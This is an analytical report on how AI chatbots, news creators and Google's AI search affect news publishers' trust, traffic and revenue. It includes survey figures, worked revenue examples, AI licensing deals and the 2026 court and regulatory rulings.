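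The case is less damaging to publishers than it first looks. People who moved from one channel to the other swapped one set of free videos for another, and the view counts don't show whether any of them read the Post less. The swap could also distort surveys, because someone who watched Jorgenson every week in 2024 and 2026 might have described him first as part of a news organisation and later as a creator. Some of the growth in creators' audiences may therefore come from journalists changing employers.

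### HugoDécrypte and young people in France

Hugo Travers built his audience on the platforms and did not bring a following from a newspaper. His brand, HugoDécrypte, now reaches 28% of people under 35 in France, according to the Reuters Institute. That is twice the reach of historic news brands such as the broadcaster TF1 and the newspaper Le Figaro in the same age group. The Institute calls him the most important single source of news for young people in the country.

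He is also harder for publishers to dismiss than a partisan commentator. His videos explain complicated stories briefly and in a neutral tone, and he has interviewed leaders such as Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. In 2025 he had more than seven million followers on TikTok and five million on Instagram, far more than the biggest traditional French news brands had there.

However, the 28% figure compares one creator with one publisher at a time. A young person in France may use TF1, Le Monde and a regional newspaper in the same week, so publishers together could reach many more people under 35 than Travers does. Reach also counts a person who sees one clip a week the same as someone who watches every day.

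He probably took more of his followers from some publishers than from others. Across the markets Fletcher studied, most people under 35 had never read newspapers regularly, so Le Figaro may have had few young readers to lose. Television news had more young viewers, so it is more plausible that a broadcaster such as TF1 has lost some to him.

TF1 has responded by working with a different YouTuber, Gaspard G, on a programme for the 2027 election that combines long political interviews with archive footage. The most useful figure will be how many of his viewers go on to watch TF1's own news. If few do, TF1 will have helped a creator make a better programme without gaining much of an audience.

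## Whether chatbots and creators lower trust in news

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 audience survey, 37% of people said they trust most news most of the time. After three years at 40%, the figure is now the lowest since the Institute began measuring trust in 2015. People trust news less when it reaches them through a chatbot or social media, but chatbots and creators probably account for only a small part of such a sudden fall. AI may be doing more damage through the fake videos and junk articles that it makes cheap to produce.

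The Reuters Institute found that trust in news fell significantly in 29 of its 48 markets, and by five points or more in 19 of them. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* lists the sharpest declines in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru. In the United States, trust dropped five points to 25%, and it is 15% among Americans on the political right.

### How far people trust news on platforms

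The chatbot figures in this table come from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the same survey report.

| What people were asked about | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| News overall | 37% |
| News on social media | 22% |
| News from chatbots, all respondents | 20% |
| News from chatbots, people who use them for news | 44% |
| News from chatbots, everyone else | 17% |

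Chatbots do slightly worse than social media among respondents as a whole. But only a tenth of respondents use chatbots for news, so the other nine-tenths dominate the average:

0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 20%

The 20% is therefore mostly the opinion of people who don't get news this way. Britain has the survey's lowest figures for both use (4%) and trust (6%).

People who already trust chatbots are several times more likely to use them for news, so the 44% doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people trust it. The link between trust and use is weaker for social media. The Institute's explanation is that people deliberately choose to ask a chatbot about the news, whereas they may keep seeing news on social media without trusting it.

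Chatbot users may trust news in general at least as much as they trust the chatbot, so the 44% does not mean that they prefer chatbots to journalism. Of the people who use chatbots for news, 38% are what the Institute calls news lovers, compared with 22% of all respondents. Trust in news has held up better among news lovers than in the population as a whole.

### What a change in the mix does to the average

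Overall trust can fall without anyone losing trust in any source. Suppose that 45% of people trust news they get directly from publishers and 22% trust news on platforms, and that 70% of the news people see comes directly from publishers. Average trust is then:

0.70 × 45% + 0.30 × 22% = 38.1%

If the direct share falls to 60%, the average becomes:

0.60 × 45% + 0.40 × 22% = 35.8%

The average has dropped by 2.3 points, although people trust each source as much as before. The Reuters Institute thinks this composition effect explains part of the 2026 fall, and expects overall trust to decline further as more news reaches people through platforms.

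The real mix of news sources has changed much more slowly than the one in the example, where each point that shifts from publishers to platforms lowers trust by 0.23 points. The share of people whose main source of news is social media or video networks rose from 22% to 30% in five years. At the example's rate, that rise would lower trust by 1.8 points, or less than 0.4 a year. A three-point fall in one year would require a shift of about 13 points, and the ten-point fall in the Philippines would require a shift of 43.

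The timing also counts against this explanation, because trust stayed at 40% for three years while audiences kept moving to platforms. The true shift may be larger, since someone's main source is only a rough guide to everything they see. But even if the effect were twice as big as this estimate, it would explain less than half of the 2026 fall in trust.

The example also assumes that people who move to a platform trust it no more than everyone else does, which is clearly wrong for chatbots. People who use chatbots for news trust them about as much as the example's respondents trust publishers (44% against 45%), so replacing publishers with chatbots would barely change the average. The 22% figure is more reliable for social media, where people see news whether or not they trust it.

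Respondents answer one general question rather than working out an average, and a person who gets most of their news from TikTok may still think of the evening bulletin when asked about "news". The composition effect occurs only to the extent that people judge news by what they see.

### Why individual brands held up

In the five countries where trust fell most, overall trust fell by much more than the rating of any single news brand changed. Jim Egan, the survey report's lead author, said in the University of Oxford's announcement that people "continue largely to trust news providers they are most familiar with".

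This makes it unlikely that newspapers and broadcasters lost trust mainly because their own work suddenly got worse, but it does not show the actual cause. Brand ratings would hold steady if people were seeing more news on platforms they distrust. They would also hold steady if politicians had persuaded people that "the media" lie, but people made an exception for the channel they watch every night.

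But publishers can't take much comfort from the brand ratings. The Reuters Institute asked how well the news media had covered six long-running stories, including the cost of living, climate change and the war in Ukraine. On average across the markets, respondents did not think the media were doing a good job on any of them. Coverage of immigration stood out, where the share who said "bad job" was 11 points higher than the share who said "good job".

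People who rely mainly on social media and video networks were more negative about the coverage of all six stories. In Spain, they gave the media a negative score on every one, while people who rely mainly on television gave positive scores on three. These figures don't show that social media made people unhappy with the coverage, because people who were already unhappy with television's coverage may have stopped watching it.

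### Politics and distrust of institutions

The Institute puts more weight on events outside journalism. It found that the countries with some of the biggest falls in trust, such as the Philippines, Thailand, Peru and Poland, shared political instability, divisive elections and a noisier information environment. It also cites the Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual international survey in which net trust in national government leaders fell by 16 points, and research showing that trust in parliaments has declined since the 2008 financial crisis.

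The Philippines had the steepest fall, from 38% to 28%. Vera Files (2026), a Filipino news organisation, links it to deep political divisions, sustained attacks on the media, and people's continued move towards social media, video, creators and AI tools. The move to platforms is much too slow to explain a ten-point fall in a year. An intense political conflict could explain it, because it can change many people's minds in a few months.

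In the United States, politicians attack outlets by name. The January forecast describes an "Offender Hall of Shame" on the White House website that lists outlets including the Washington Post, CBS News and CNN. If such attacks work, they should lower trust in the listed outlets as well as in news generally. The finding about steady brands comes from the five countries with the largest falls, so it doesn't show whether this has happened in America.

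Suspicion about who controls the news also goes with low trust. Respondents in Serbia and Slovakia were among the most worried about the influence of politicians, media owners and organised crime on coverage, and both countries are among the five with the lowest trust. These worries have little to do with chatbots or creators, but they explain the low trust in those two countries better than they explain why trust fell in so many others in the same year.

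Ireland had one of the sharpest falls in trust, but political turmoil is a harder explanation to apply there because the Institute does not include Ireland among its examples. A few days before the country's 2025 presidential election, a fake video circulated in which the eventual winner, Catherine Connolly, seemed to announce her withdrawal. One video cannot account for a national decline, but such videos might make people less sure of everything they see.

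Across all markets, 62% of people are concerned about what is real and fake online, up four points in a year. The increase was at least four points in every Western European market, and reached eight in the Netherlands and nine in Belgium. The Institute attributes the rise to deepfakes, low-quality AI content, political misinformation and unease about social networks. AI could therefore lower trust even among people who never ask a chatbot for the news, and so affect far more than a tenth of the population.

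### How often chatbots got the news wrong

Chatbots might also lower trust through their mistakes. One of the largest tests of their accuracy is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put common news questions, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. According to DW, the German international broadcaster that took part, the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

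*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, an article on the trade site journalism.co.uk, gives the last three figures in this table. The first figure comes from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The article's headline is a common summary of the results.

| Result | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Some problem, however small | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
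| Serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem | 20% |

The headline is too strong if "error" means a false statement, because the 45% also includes answers with accurate facts and a misleading source. Newman makes a similar mistake when he writes that, according to the study, chatbots misrepresent the news almost half the time. The 20% is closer to what most readers would understand by getting the news wrong, and it is still high for a service that answers questions about elections and wars.

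Gemini raised the average considerably. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of sourcing problems, which affected 72% of its answers but under 25% of those from each of the other assistants. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant issues in about 35% of theirs.

The assistants were already improving. The BBC's first study, published in February 2025, found significant issues in 51% of answers. That figure fell to 37% in the second round when the EBU and BBC compared only the BBC's own results. The 45% figure covers many more newsrooms and languages, so comparing it with the original 51% shows an improvement of six points instead of 14.

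The companies have since replaced the models that the broadcasters tested, so the 45% figure doesn't show how often today's chatbots go wrong. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which suits a product that changes every few months.

The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because they compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and digital services. Hiding the assistants' names stopped reviewers from favouring one company over another, but it could not remove a general prejudice against AI, because they knew that a machine had written every answer. Mixing in some answers by journalists would have dealt with this and shown how many significant issues the reviewers found in human work.

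### Whether readers notice, and whom they blame

The EBU argues that these errors endanger public trust. In remarks quoted by DW, it warned that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all". But its study examined chatbots' answers without studying their readers, and an error can lower a reader's trust only if the reader notices it.

The technology site Dataconomy reports BBC research in which over a third of British adults said they trusted AI to summarise news accurately. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only 6% in Britain said they trusted news from chatbots, but the two surveys asked different questions. People might trust software to shorten a journalist's article and still not want it to decide what the news is. If the BBC's figure is roughly right, the more immediate danger is that people believe wrong answers, which would misinform them without changing their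 trust in news.

A reader who spots a mistake in a chatbot's answer could blame the chatbot or the publisher it names. ASIS International notes that chatbots can damage a news outlet's credibility by attributing false information to it. Someone who sees a wrong casualty figure next to the BBC's name may reasonably think the BBC got it wrong.

The reader could find out by opening the original article. According to the Reuters Institute, people who click through from chatbots are more likely than those who come from search or social media to say they want to verify the story or learn about its source, and less likely to say they want more detail (51%, against 59% for search and 60% for social media). Those who check will usually see where the mistake came from. But chatbots send publishers so few visits that most readers probably never check, and any damage to the publisher's reputation would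 go uncorrected.

The steady brand ratings suggest this damage has been small so far, but they are a weak test because too few people get news from chatbots for the harm to show up clearly in a national survey. An experiment could measure the harm directly by showing people the same wrong answer with and without a publisher's name, then asking how much they trust that publisher.

Chatbots can also influence a publisher's reputation, because a third of the people who use them for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is. This is especially common in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score low on press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Publishers would struggle to offer the same service, because readers have good reason to doubt a newspaper's assessment of itself or its rivals.

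### How people rate creators

The 2026 survey asked people to compare news from creators with news from traditional outlets. This table shows which they rated higher.

| Quality | All respondents | People who get news from creators |
|---|---|---|
| Entertaining | Creators | Creators |
| Easy to understand | Creators | Creators |
| Relatable | Creators | Creators |
| Trustworthy | Traditional outlets | Creators |
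| Impartial | Traditional outlets | Creators |

People who get news from creators prefer them on every quality the Reuters Institute asked about, but they rank creators' strengths in the same order as everyone else. Both groups see being trustworthy and impartial as less of a strength for creators than being entertaining or relatable.

As with chatbots, the poor ratings come largely from people who don't use the service. Users often have a specific reason for their trust. A 48-year-old American woman told the Institute's researchers that creators' news "doesn't feel like someone talking down to you". A 28-year-old Norwegian man said he got more from a YouTuber who had clearly researched one subject than from traditional media, which have to cover many things at once. He was less interested when a YouTuber had merely shared something.

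Young people view creators the most favourably. In France, those aged 18 to 24 rate creators as more authentic, knowledgeable and trustworthy than mainstream media, according to the Reuters Institute's chapter on creators. Newman's forecast cites an American poll in which teenagers widely believed that journalists make up quotes and are less impartial than content creators. If young people keep these opinions as they get older, traditional outlets' current advantage in trust will shrink.

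Trust in creators is sometimes misplaced. The Reuters Institute's 2025 study of creators cites well-documented cases of false or misleading information about politics, health and climate change. Followers may trust a video because they like the person in it, even if its claims are false.

### Whether creators cause distrust or benefit from it

Creators could lower trust in established news by telling their followers that it is biased or dishonest. In Peru, they have challenged what protesters saw as bias in the mainstream media and amplified rural and indigenous voices. Peru also had one of the largest falls in trust. But according to the Reuters Institute, deep distrust of traditional media came first and left a gap that creators filled.

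It gives a similar account of the United States, calling lack of trust in mainstream media a key reason people rely on creators. Americans who get their news mostly or only from creators are three times as likely as the general population to find creators more trustworthy than mainstream media. This would fit with people turning to creators after losing trust in newspapers and television.

The two processes can strengthen each other. A viewer who distrusts CNN starts watching Tucker Carlson, hears more reasons to distrust CNN, and watches CNN even less. The Institute found that Americans who get news only from creators are more likely to place themselves on the far left or far right, and suggests that relying on creators could reinforce extreme views. They may equally have held those views before they found the creators. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but an experiment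 that randomly assigned people creators to follow could.

Comparisons between countries only modestly support the idea that creators cause distrust. Thailand and Peru combine heavy reliance on creators with steep falls in trust, but Ireland, which has few news creators of its own, also had one of the steepest falls. Kenya and Nigeria rely on creators more than any other country in the survey, yet neither is on Vera Files' list of the five countries with the sharpest declines. One year's change in a handful of countries could easily be misleading, and creators may reduce trust too slowly for the effect to show in a single year.

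### Whether AI junk will send people back

Many news executives hope that AI will eventually make people value established publishers more. In the Reuters Institute's January survey, 52% agreed that the spread of deepfakes and AI slop (low-quality content mass-produced with AI) could strengthen the position of news media. Edward Roussel, head of digital at The Times and Sunday Times, expects "growing demand for human-checked, high-quality journalism". Justin Stevens, director of news at Australia's ABC, believes the public is already looking for it.

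The reasoning is plausible. When any video in a feed might be fake, a publisher with a reputation to lose gives people a quick way to decide what to believe. TikTok has said it hosts more than a billion AI videos, and the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified over 4,000 fake news sites that use generative AI. Many people also still want impartial news, which good publishers try to provide. In the June survey, 45% preferred news that does not take sides, more than twice the share who preferred news that matched their own point of view.

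Newman thinks some of this hope "may be wishful thinking". People who are unsure what is true won't necessarily turn to a newspaper, because in most countries a significant share of them deeply distrust the news media. Some are happy to check a claim by reading other users' comments or asking a chatbot. Platforms also have a commercial reason to keep junk from spoiling their feeds, and if they succeed, people will have less need to leave.

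The June survey supports Newman so far. Concern about false information rose by four points, but the use of social media and video networks for news also rose, by three. The Institute says people put convenience ahead of confidence. They still trust the leading brands, but weekly use of news sites and apps has fallen by 12 points since 2020. A general return to trusted brands would have shown up as more people going directly to publishers, though an early return might be too small to see in these averages, or limited to subscribers.

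The hope also depends on people being able to tell a real publisher from an imitation. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, automated "zombie" local news sites now outnumber real ones in the United States. Someone fooled by one may also become more suspicious of the real local paper. Publishers and technology companies have developed a standard called C2PA, which attaches a record of an image or video's origin and edits. Fewer than 1% of the news images and videos published worldwide carry such a record, and anyone who reposts a file can easily remove it.

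Publishers' own use of AI can also lower trust in news. The Washington Post launched an AI-generated podcast service even though internal tests had shown that it misattributed quotes and misinterpreted facts, so listeners could rightly blame the Post for any such mistakes they heard.

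## What lost search traffic costs and whether AI companies' payments can replace it

When search traffic falls, a publisher loses advertising income at once and subscription income over the following years. AI companies' payments replace only a small part of the lost income. The large deals whose prices are public are worth about 1% of the publisher's revenue, and most publishers have no deal.

### What a publisher loses straight away

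Take an invented site with 10 million visits a month, 40% of them from search. If the average forecast in Newman's survey comes true and search traffic falls by 43%, the site loses:

10,000,000 × 0.40 × 0.43 = 1,720,000 visits a month

At two pages a visit, the site loses 3.44 million page views a month. If each page carries three advertisements that each earn $5 per thousand views, a thousand page views earn $15. The site then loses $51,600 a month, or about $620,000 a year. That is 17% of the $300,000 a month it used to earn from advertising.

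The effect on profit is worse, because a newsroom costs almost the same to run when fewer people read each story. If the site spent $270,000 a month and its only revenue came from advertising, a monthly profit of $30,000 would become a loss of $21,600.

The result depends heavily on how much of a site's traffic comes from search. This table keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Visits that come from search | Visits lost per month | Advertising lost per month | Fall in advertising income |
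|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 516,000 | $15,480 | 5% |
| 40% | 1,720,000 | $51,600 | 17% |
| 60% | 2,580,000 | $77,400 | 26% |

Search supplied 12% of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026. That share is low partly because publishers had already lost much of their search traffic, so it may make the top row look more realistic than it is.

The example probably overstates the value of each lost visit, because people who arrive from search often read one page and leave. At 1.3 pages a visit, the monthly loss would be $33,540. The example may also understate the number of visits lost. If search traffic fell for three years at the 40% annual rate in Chartbeat's latest data, the site would lose $94,080 a month.

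Reach, the owner of the Daily Mirror, had revenue of about £540 million in 2024, including about £130 million from digital, and an adjusted operating profit of about £102 million. If, for illustration, half of the digital revenue depended on visits from Google and those visits fell by 43%, Reach would lose about £28 million. That is only 5% of its revenue but more than a quarter of its profit. Print still brings in most of its money, which limits the damage for now, but print income is shrinking too.

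Some publishers have lost search traffic without losing revenue. People Inc., which publishes People magazine and many lifestyle titles, said in 2025 that Google search's share of its traffic had fallen from 54% to 24% in two years. Its digital revenue still grew by 9% in the third quarter of that year. The company sells advertising on other services as well as its own pages, and its well-known brands attract advertisers. A regional newspaper with the same fall in search traffic would find it much harder to maintain its revenue.

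### The slower loss of subscribers

Suppose the invented site also sells subscriptions at $10 a month, one visit in 5,000 leads to a subscription, and the average subscriber stays for two years. Before its traffic falls, 2,000 people subscribe each month and one subscriber in 24 leaves, so the total holds steady at 48,000.

With 1.72 million fewer visits, only 1,656 people join each month. The number of subscribers drifts down towards a new balance of 39,744, which is 8,256 lower. The loss after *t* months is:

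8,256 × (1 − (23/24)^t)

| Time after the fall | Subscribers lost | Subscription income lost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 344 | $3,440 |
| 1 year | 3,302 | $33,020 |
| 2 years | 5,283 | $52,830 |
| 3 years | 6,472 | $64,720 |
| Eventually | 8,256 | $82,560 |

The publisher would barely notice the loss in the first month, but after about two years it would be losing more from subscriptions than from advertising. The first year's subscription income would show less than half of the damage.

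The assumption most likely to be wrong is that search visitors subscribe as often as everyone else. Someone who opens a newspaper's app every morning is more likely to subscribe than someone who looked up the date of a bank holiday. If search visitors were half as likely as the average visitor to subscribe, every figure in the table would halve. Ed Hyatt, who runs search strategy for the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, says in *How The Wall Street Journal is strategizing for ‘Google zero’* (Guaglione, 2025) that "not every click is equal." He thinks publishers should always have been trying to bring readers into their own "ecosystem". That is sensible advice for a newspaper people will pay for, but it still requires some first-time visitors.

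Publishers as a group are not finding many new paying readers. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 audience survey, 17% of people paid for online news, a share that has stayed flat. A publisher can still grow by winning subscribers from rivals or persuading people to take a second subscription.

Many are trying to earn more from each subscriber instead. USA Today Co., the largest American newspaper group and formerly called Gannett, reported 30% fewer subscribers and 27% more revenue per user. If both figures describe the same subscribers, its subscription revenue fell by about 11%:

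0.70 × 1.27 ≈ 0.89

To keep its subscription revenue level, the company would have needed 43% more from each remaining subscriber. The 27% increase also doesn't prove that readers accepted higher prices. Imagine 100 subscribers, of whom 70 pay $10 a month and 30 are on a $3 trial. They pay $7.90 on average. If all 30 trial subscribers leave, the average rises 27% to $10, although nobody is paying more. The company could be better off without people who would never have paid full price. But full-price subscribers come from trials, so a publisher with fewer trial subscribers each year will eventually run out of people to convert.

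The New York Times is the usual counterexample. Google search supplies a little over a third of its traffic, down from 44% three years earlier, according to Similarweb estimates reported in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Yet the Times added about 460,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter of 2025. It also sells games, recipes and sports coverage, and few other newspapers have anything similar to offer.

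### What AI companies pay for

A licensing deal is a contract under which an AI company pays to use a publisher's content. The price can be based on any of four things, and many contracts combine them.

An AI company that pays for training rights can use a publisher's articles to build or improve a model. It may need the archive only once, and it cannot easily remove the articles' influence from the finished model. The publisher therefore has the most bargaining power before it hands over the archive, though its new articles keep some value for later models.

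Payment for live access covers articles that a chatbot looks up when someone asks a question. It suits news better than payment for training does, because a model trained in the spring has no information about an autumn election, so the AI company has to keep paying if it wants the publisher's coverage. It is also riskier for the publisher, since a chatbot with good access to its stories gives people less reason to visit its site.

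A publisher paid by use earns money each time a crawler fetches one of its pages or an AI answer draws on one. Neil Vogel, chief executive of People Inc., has compared his company's pay-by-use deal with Microsoft to ordering "a la carte" and its deal with OpenAI to an all-you-can-eat buffet. A fixed fee is safer for the publisher if chatbots use little of its work, but payment by use is better if they use a lot.

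Whether a payment per use replaces lost advertising depends heavily on whether a "use" means a fetch or an answer. In the invented example, each visit earned three cents in advertising (two pages at $15 per thousand). If an AI company fetches an article once and uses it in 1,000 answers, and one answer in ten replaces a visit, the publisher loses 100 visits and $3. A payment of one cent per fetch would bring in one cent, while one cent per answer would bring in $10.

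The last method is a share of revenue. In August 2025 Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, announced a $5 monthly subscription called Comet Plus and said publishers would receive 80% of the money. With a million subscribers, publishers would have $4 million a month to divide. A publisher that accounted for 1% of usage would get $40,000, which is less than the $51,600 the invented site lost from advertising. The publisher also shares the risk that the product fails.

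### How the known deals compare

Most contracts are confidential. The prices in this table come from press reports, mainly in the Wall Street Journal and Adweek, except for Perplexity's, which the company announced.

| Deal | Announced | Price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | Potentially over $250 million in five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology | Current and archived articles |
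| Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) and OpenAI | May 2024 | At least $16 million a year | Training and use in answers, with a fixed and a variable payment |
| The New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Training, and summaries and excerpts in Amazon's products |
| Publishers in Perplexity's Comet Plus | August 2025 | 80% of subscription revenue, with an initial pool of $42.5 million | Visits, citations and use by AI agents |

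News Corp's deal is worth about $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. That is twice the New York Times's annual figure, but it covers several newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal, The Times of London and The Australian. Any part paid in credits for OpenAI's products is worth less than cash to a company that would not otherwise have bought them.

Amazon's payment to the Times equals at most 1% of the newspaper's 2024 revenue of about $2.6 billion. Dotdash Meredith's AI payment was a similar share of its revenue. News Corp's is about 0.6% of its total revenue, or about 1% excluding its book publishing and property businesses. If AI companies paid the invented site an amount equal to 1% of its advertising and subscription revenue, it would get about $94,000 a year. That would replace 15% of its lost advertising revenue and leave nothing to replace its lost subscription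 revenue.

Comparing licensing fees with revenue understates their value, because the publisher has already paid for the articles and nearly all of the fee is profit. The Times had an adjusted operating profit of about $455 million in 2024, and Amazon's payment would add roughly 5% to that. A modest fee could save jobs at a publisher close to breaking even.

These publishers also do not need the fee to replace all their lost traffic, because chatbots account for only some of the fall. Google, whose summaries reduced visits to publishers' sites, is responsible for most of the lost clicks, but OpenAI and Amazon were the quickest to pay.

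Most executives in Newman's survey did not expect much from licensing. Only 20% thought it would bring in substantial income, while 49% expected a minor contribution and another 20% expected nothing. "Substantial" has no fixed meaning, but if it means more than the 1% or so in the known deals, the first group expects much better terms than even the New York Times obtained.

Publishers might get these payments from AI companies. The early contracts run for fixed periods, and publishers will learn at renewal what news is worth to companies that no longer need an archive and have far more users than in 2024. AI companies could also decide they can do without most publishers. Dozens of sites carry the same general news, so AI companies have reason to pay only one or two reliable suppliers.

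### Who gets nothing

Licensing deals leave out most local papers, small specialist sites and publishers in languages with few speakers. Each has too little material to justify a negotiation, and few can afford to sue a company that takes it anyway. Small sites lost 60% of their search referrals over two years, compared with 22% for large ones, so licensing money is going mainly to the publishers that lost a smaller share of their search traffic.

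A local newspaper has little bargaining power with AI companies on its own, even though nobody else reports its council meetings. Few people ask a chatbot about any one council, so the paper's work is worth little to a company with hundreds of millions of users unless thousands of such papers sell together.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025, is a standard way for websites to state their terms in a form that software can read. It extends robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. A site can allow free use, ask for credit, or demand payment per crawl or per answer. The RSL Collective, a non-profit body, negotiates for its members and shares out the proceeds, much as music-rights societies collect fees from radio stations and pay songwriters. Early supporters included Reddit, Yahoo and People Inc. Danish publishers have gone further and bargain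 with technology companies through a joint organisation for the whole country's press.

A collective saves each publisher the cost of its own lawyers and gives the AI company one contract to sign, but it can't force the company to sign. No large AI company had committed to RSL when it launched, and a crawler can ignore robots.txt. Firms that handle traffic between websites and visitors, such as Cloudflare and Fastly, can block crawlers that don't pay, but only those they can identify. According to a Digiday headline from September 2026, 300 media executives, some from Condé Nast and Hearst, were backing a federal "bad bots" bill on AI scraping.

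Even perfect blocking would also leave the hardest case unsolved, because publishers want Google's crawler to visit.

### Why refusing Google is different

A publisher that objects to OpenAI's use of its articles can block OpenAI's crawlers, losing a few referrals from ChatGPT but keeping its place in Google's results. But Google uses the same crawler for ordinary search and AI Overviews, so a publisher that blocked it would disappear from both.

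Google offered narrower controls before 2026, but none let a site opt out of AI Overviews and keep its ordinary search listings intact. One, called Google-Extended, let a site keep its pages out of training for Gemini models but had no effect on AI Overviews. Another let a site stop Google from showing any text from a page. This kept the page out of AI Overviews but also removed the description under its ordinary link, which helps people decide whether to click.

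Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and The Hollywood Reporter, said it was forced to choose between supplying Google's AI with content for free and risking its visibility in search. OpenAI could not have imposed such terms, because a publisher can survive without ChatGPT's referrals.

Google announced a real opt-out in June 2026, as the British regulator was ordering one. A site can now exclude its content from AI Overviews and AI Mode and stay in ordinary search. Whether a publisher gains by using it depends on what Google does next. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the first ordinary result got 0.23 clicks per search without an Overview and 0.12 with one. Consider a newspaper that ranks first on a million such searches a month:

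| What happens | Clicks on the first result |
|---|---|
| The newspaper stays in and the Overview appears | About 120,000 |
| It opts out and Google writes the Overview from other sites | About 120,000 |
| It opts out and no Overview appears | About 230,000 |

In the second case, the newspaper gains nothing and loses any clicks on its link inside the Overview. This is the likely outcome for a story that dozens of publishers have covered. Each newspaper does better by staying in, even if all of them would do better by leaving together. They cannot simply agree to leave, because a joint boycott by competitors could break competition law.

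The third case is more plausible for an exclusive investigation, at least until other sites summarise it. The opt-out is therefore most useful to publishers with original reporting, and of little use to those that depend on general news or recipes. It may also help a publisher that never uses it. The UK regulator thinks it strengthens publishers' position when they negotiate content deals, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026). For the reasons above, Google should take the threat of an opt-out more seriously from a group of publishers, or one with exclusive material, than from a single general newspaper.

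Google has begun to pay some publishers, and Abu-Fadel describes two separate schemes. About 400 publishers, including the Washington Post, CNN, Axios and the Financial Times, take part in Google's News AI pilot. Google is also testing payments for content used in AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to The Information and Digiday. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that roughly 100 publishers are in a paid pilot for those features and Gemini.

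The second scheme matters more because it would compensate publishers for the product that removes their clicks. Its terms are not public, so outsiders cannot compare the payments with the visits publishers have lost. Google is also not committed to anything after the test ends.

### American courts reject the publishers' case

Penske Media Corporation sued Google in federal court in Washington in September 2025. Its argument depends on the old exchange in which publishers let Google copy their pages and Google sent them readers. Penske called this a "fundamental fair exchange" that made the open internet possible, according to PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain* (2026). In its *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 12 February, the company asked the court to let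 the case go ahead.

The suit relied on several theories of competition law. One was reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful company does business with a supplier only if the supplier also gives it something else. Penske said Google did this by making search traffic depend on publishers providing free material for AI. Another was tying, in which a company supplies one product only to those who accept another. Penske also accused Google of using the arrangement to protect its monopoly in search.

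Google answered that it had only declined to deal on Penske's preferred terms. Law360's *Penske Media Corporation et al v. Google LLC et al* summarises this as a lawful "refusal to deal". The defence is strong in the United States, where courts generally let even a dominant company choose its trading partners and terms.

Judge Amit Mehta had already dismissed a similar case by mid-April 2026, a proposed class action by two local publishers, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers. His court's *Memorandum Opinion* places that case in a "volley of antitrust lawsuits" over Google's dominance in search. According to the Capitol Forum's *Dismissal of News Publisher Suit Against Google’s AI Summaries Is Setback* (2026), Penske's suit might still survive.

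On 30 September Mehta dismissed Penske's suit along with one from Chegg, an education company. *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026) quotes his central finding on the supposed bargain, that "an expectation is not an agreement". Publishers hoped for traffic when they opened their pages to Google, but Google never promised it. According to 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, the tying claim failed because the companies had not shown that AI answers and search were separate products, and the attempted monopolisation claim failed because they had defined the market too vaguely. Their state-law claims ended without a hearing.

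Mehta had already ruled against Google in 2024, in the government's case over its dominance in search. In this ruling, PYMNTS reports, he acknowledged the financial pressure on publishers but said competition law was no substitute for legislation on the economic effects of new technology. He found that these claims did not describe a breach of federal competition law even if AI Overviews reduce visits to publishers' sites, so the ruling does not settle whether they do.

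It also doesn't cover copyright cases. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles without permission. The court in such a case decides whether the copying was lawful, so the publisher doesn't have to prove that anyone abused a dominant position. A victory could raise the price every AI company pays for licences. But Google can argue that publishers allowed its crawler onto their sites, which makes copyright harder to use against AI Overviews than against a chatbot.

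### Britain orders an opt-out

British law lets the CMA set rules for a company with entrenched market power without first proving that it broke the law. On 3 June 2026, the CMA used this power to require Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover without removing it from search or harming its ranking. Google must also credit publishers with clear links and let them keep their content out of fine-tuning, in which developers refine an already trained model. CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) reports that Google has nine months to comply, until about March 2027, though the CMA expects some important changes sooner. Google must then file regular compliance reports.

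The CMA in London can regulate AI Overviews because it treats them as part of search. A similar view led to the opposite result in Washington, where Mehta rejected publishers' tying claim because they could not show that AI answers were separate from search.

Publishers will find the promise about ranking hard to check. If a site opts out and then slips from second place to fifth, its publisher cannot easily tell whether Google punished the site or changed its ranking system that week. A separate CMA measure should help. Saran (2026) reports in *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* that it requires Google to rank ordinary results objectively.

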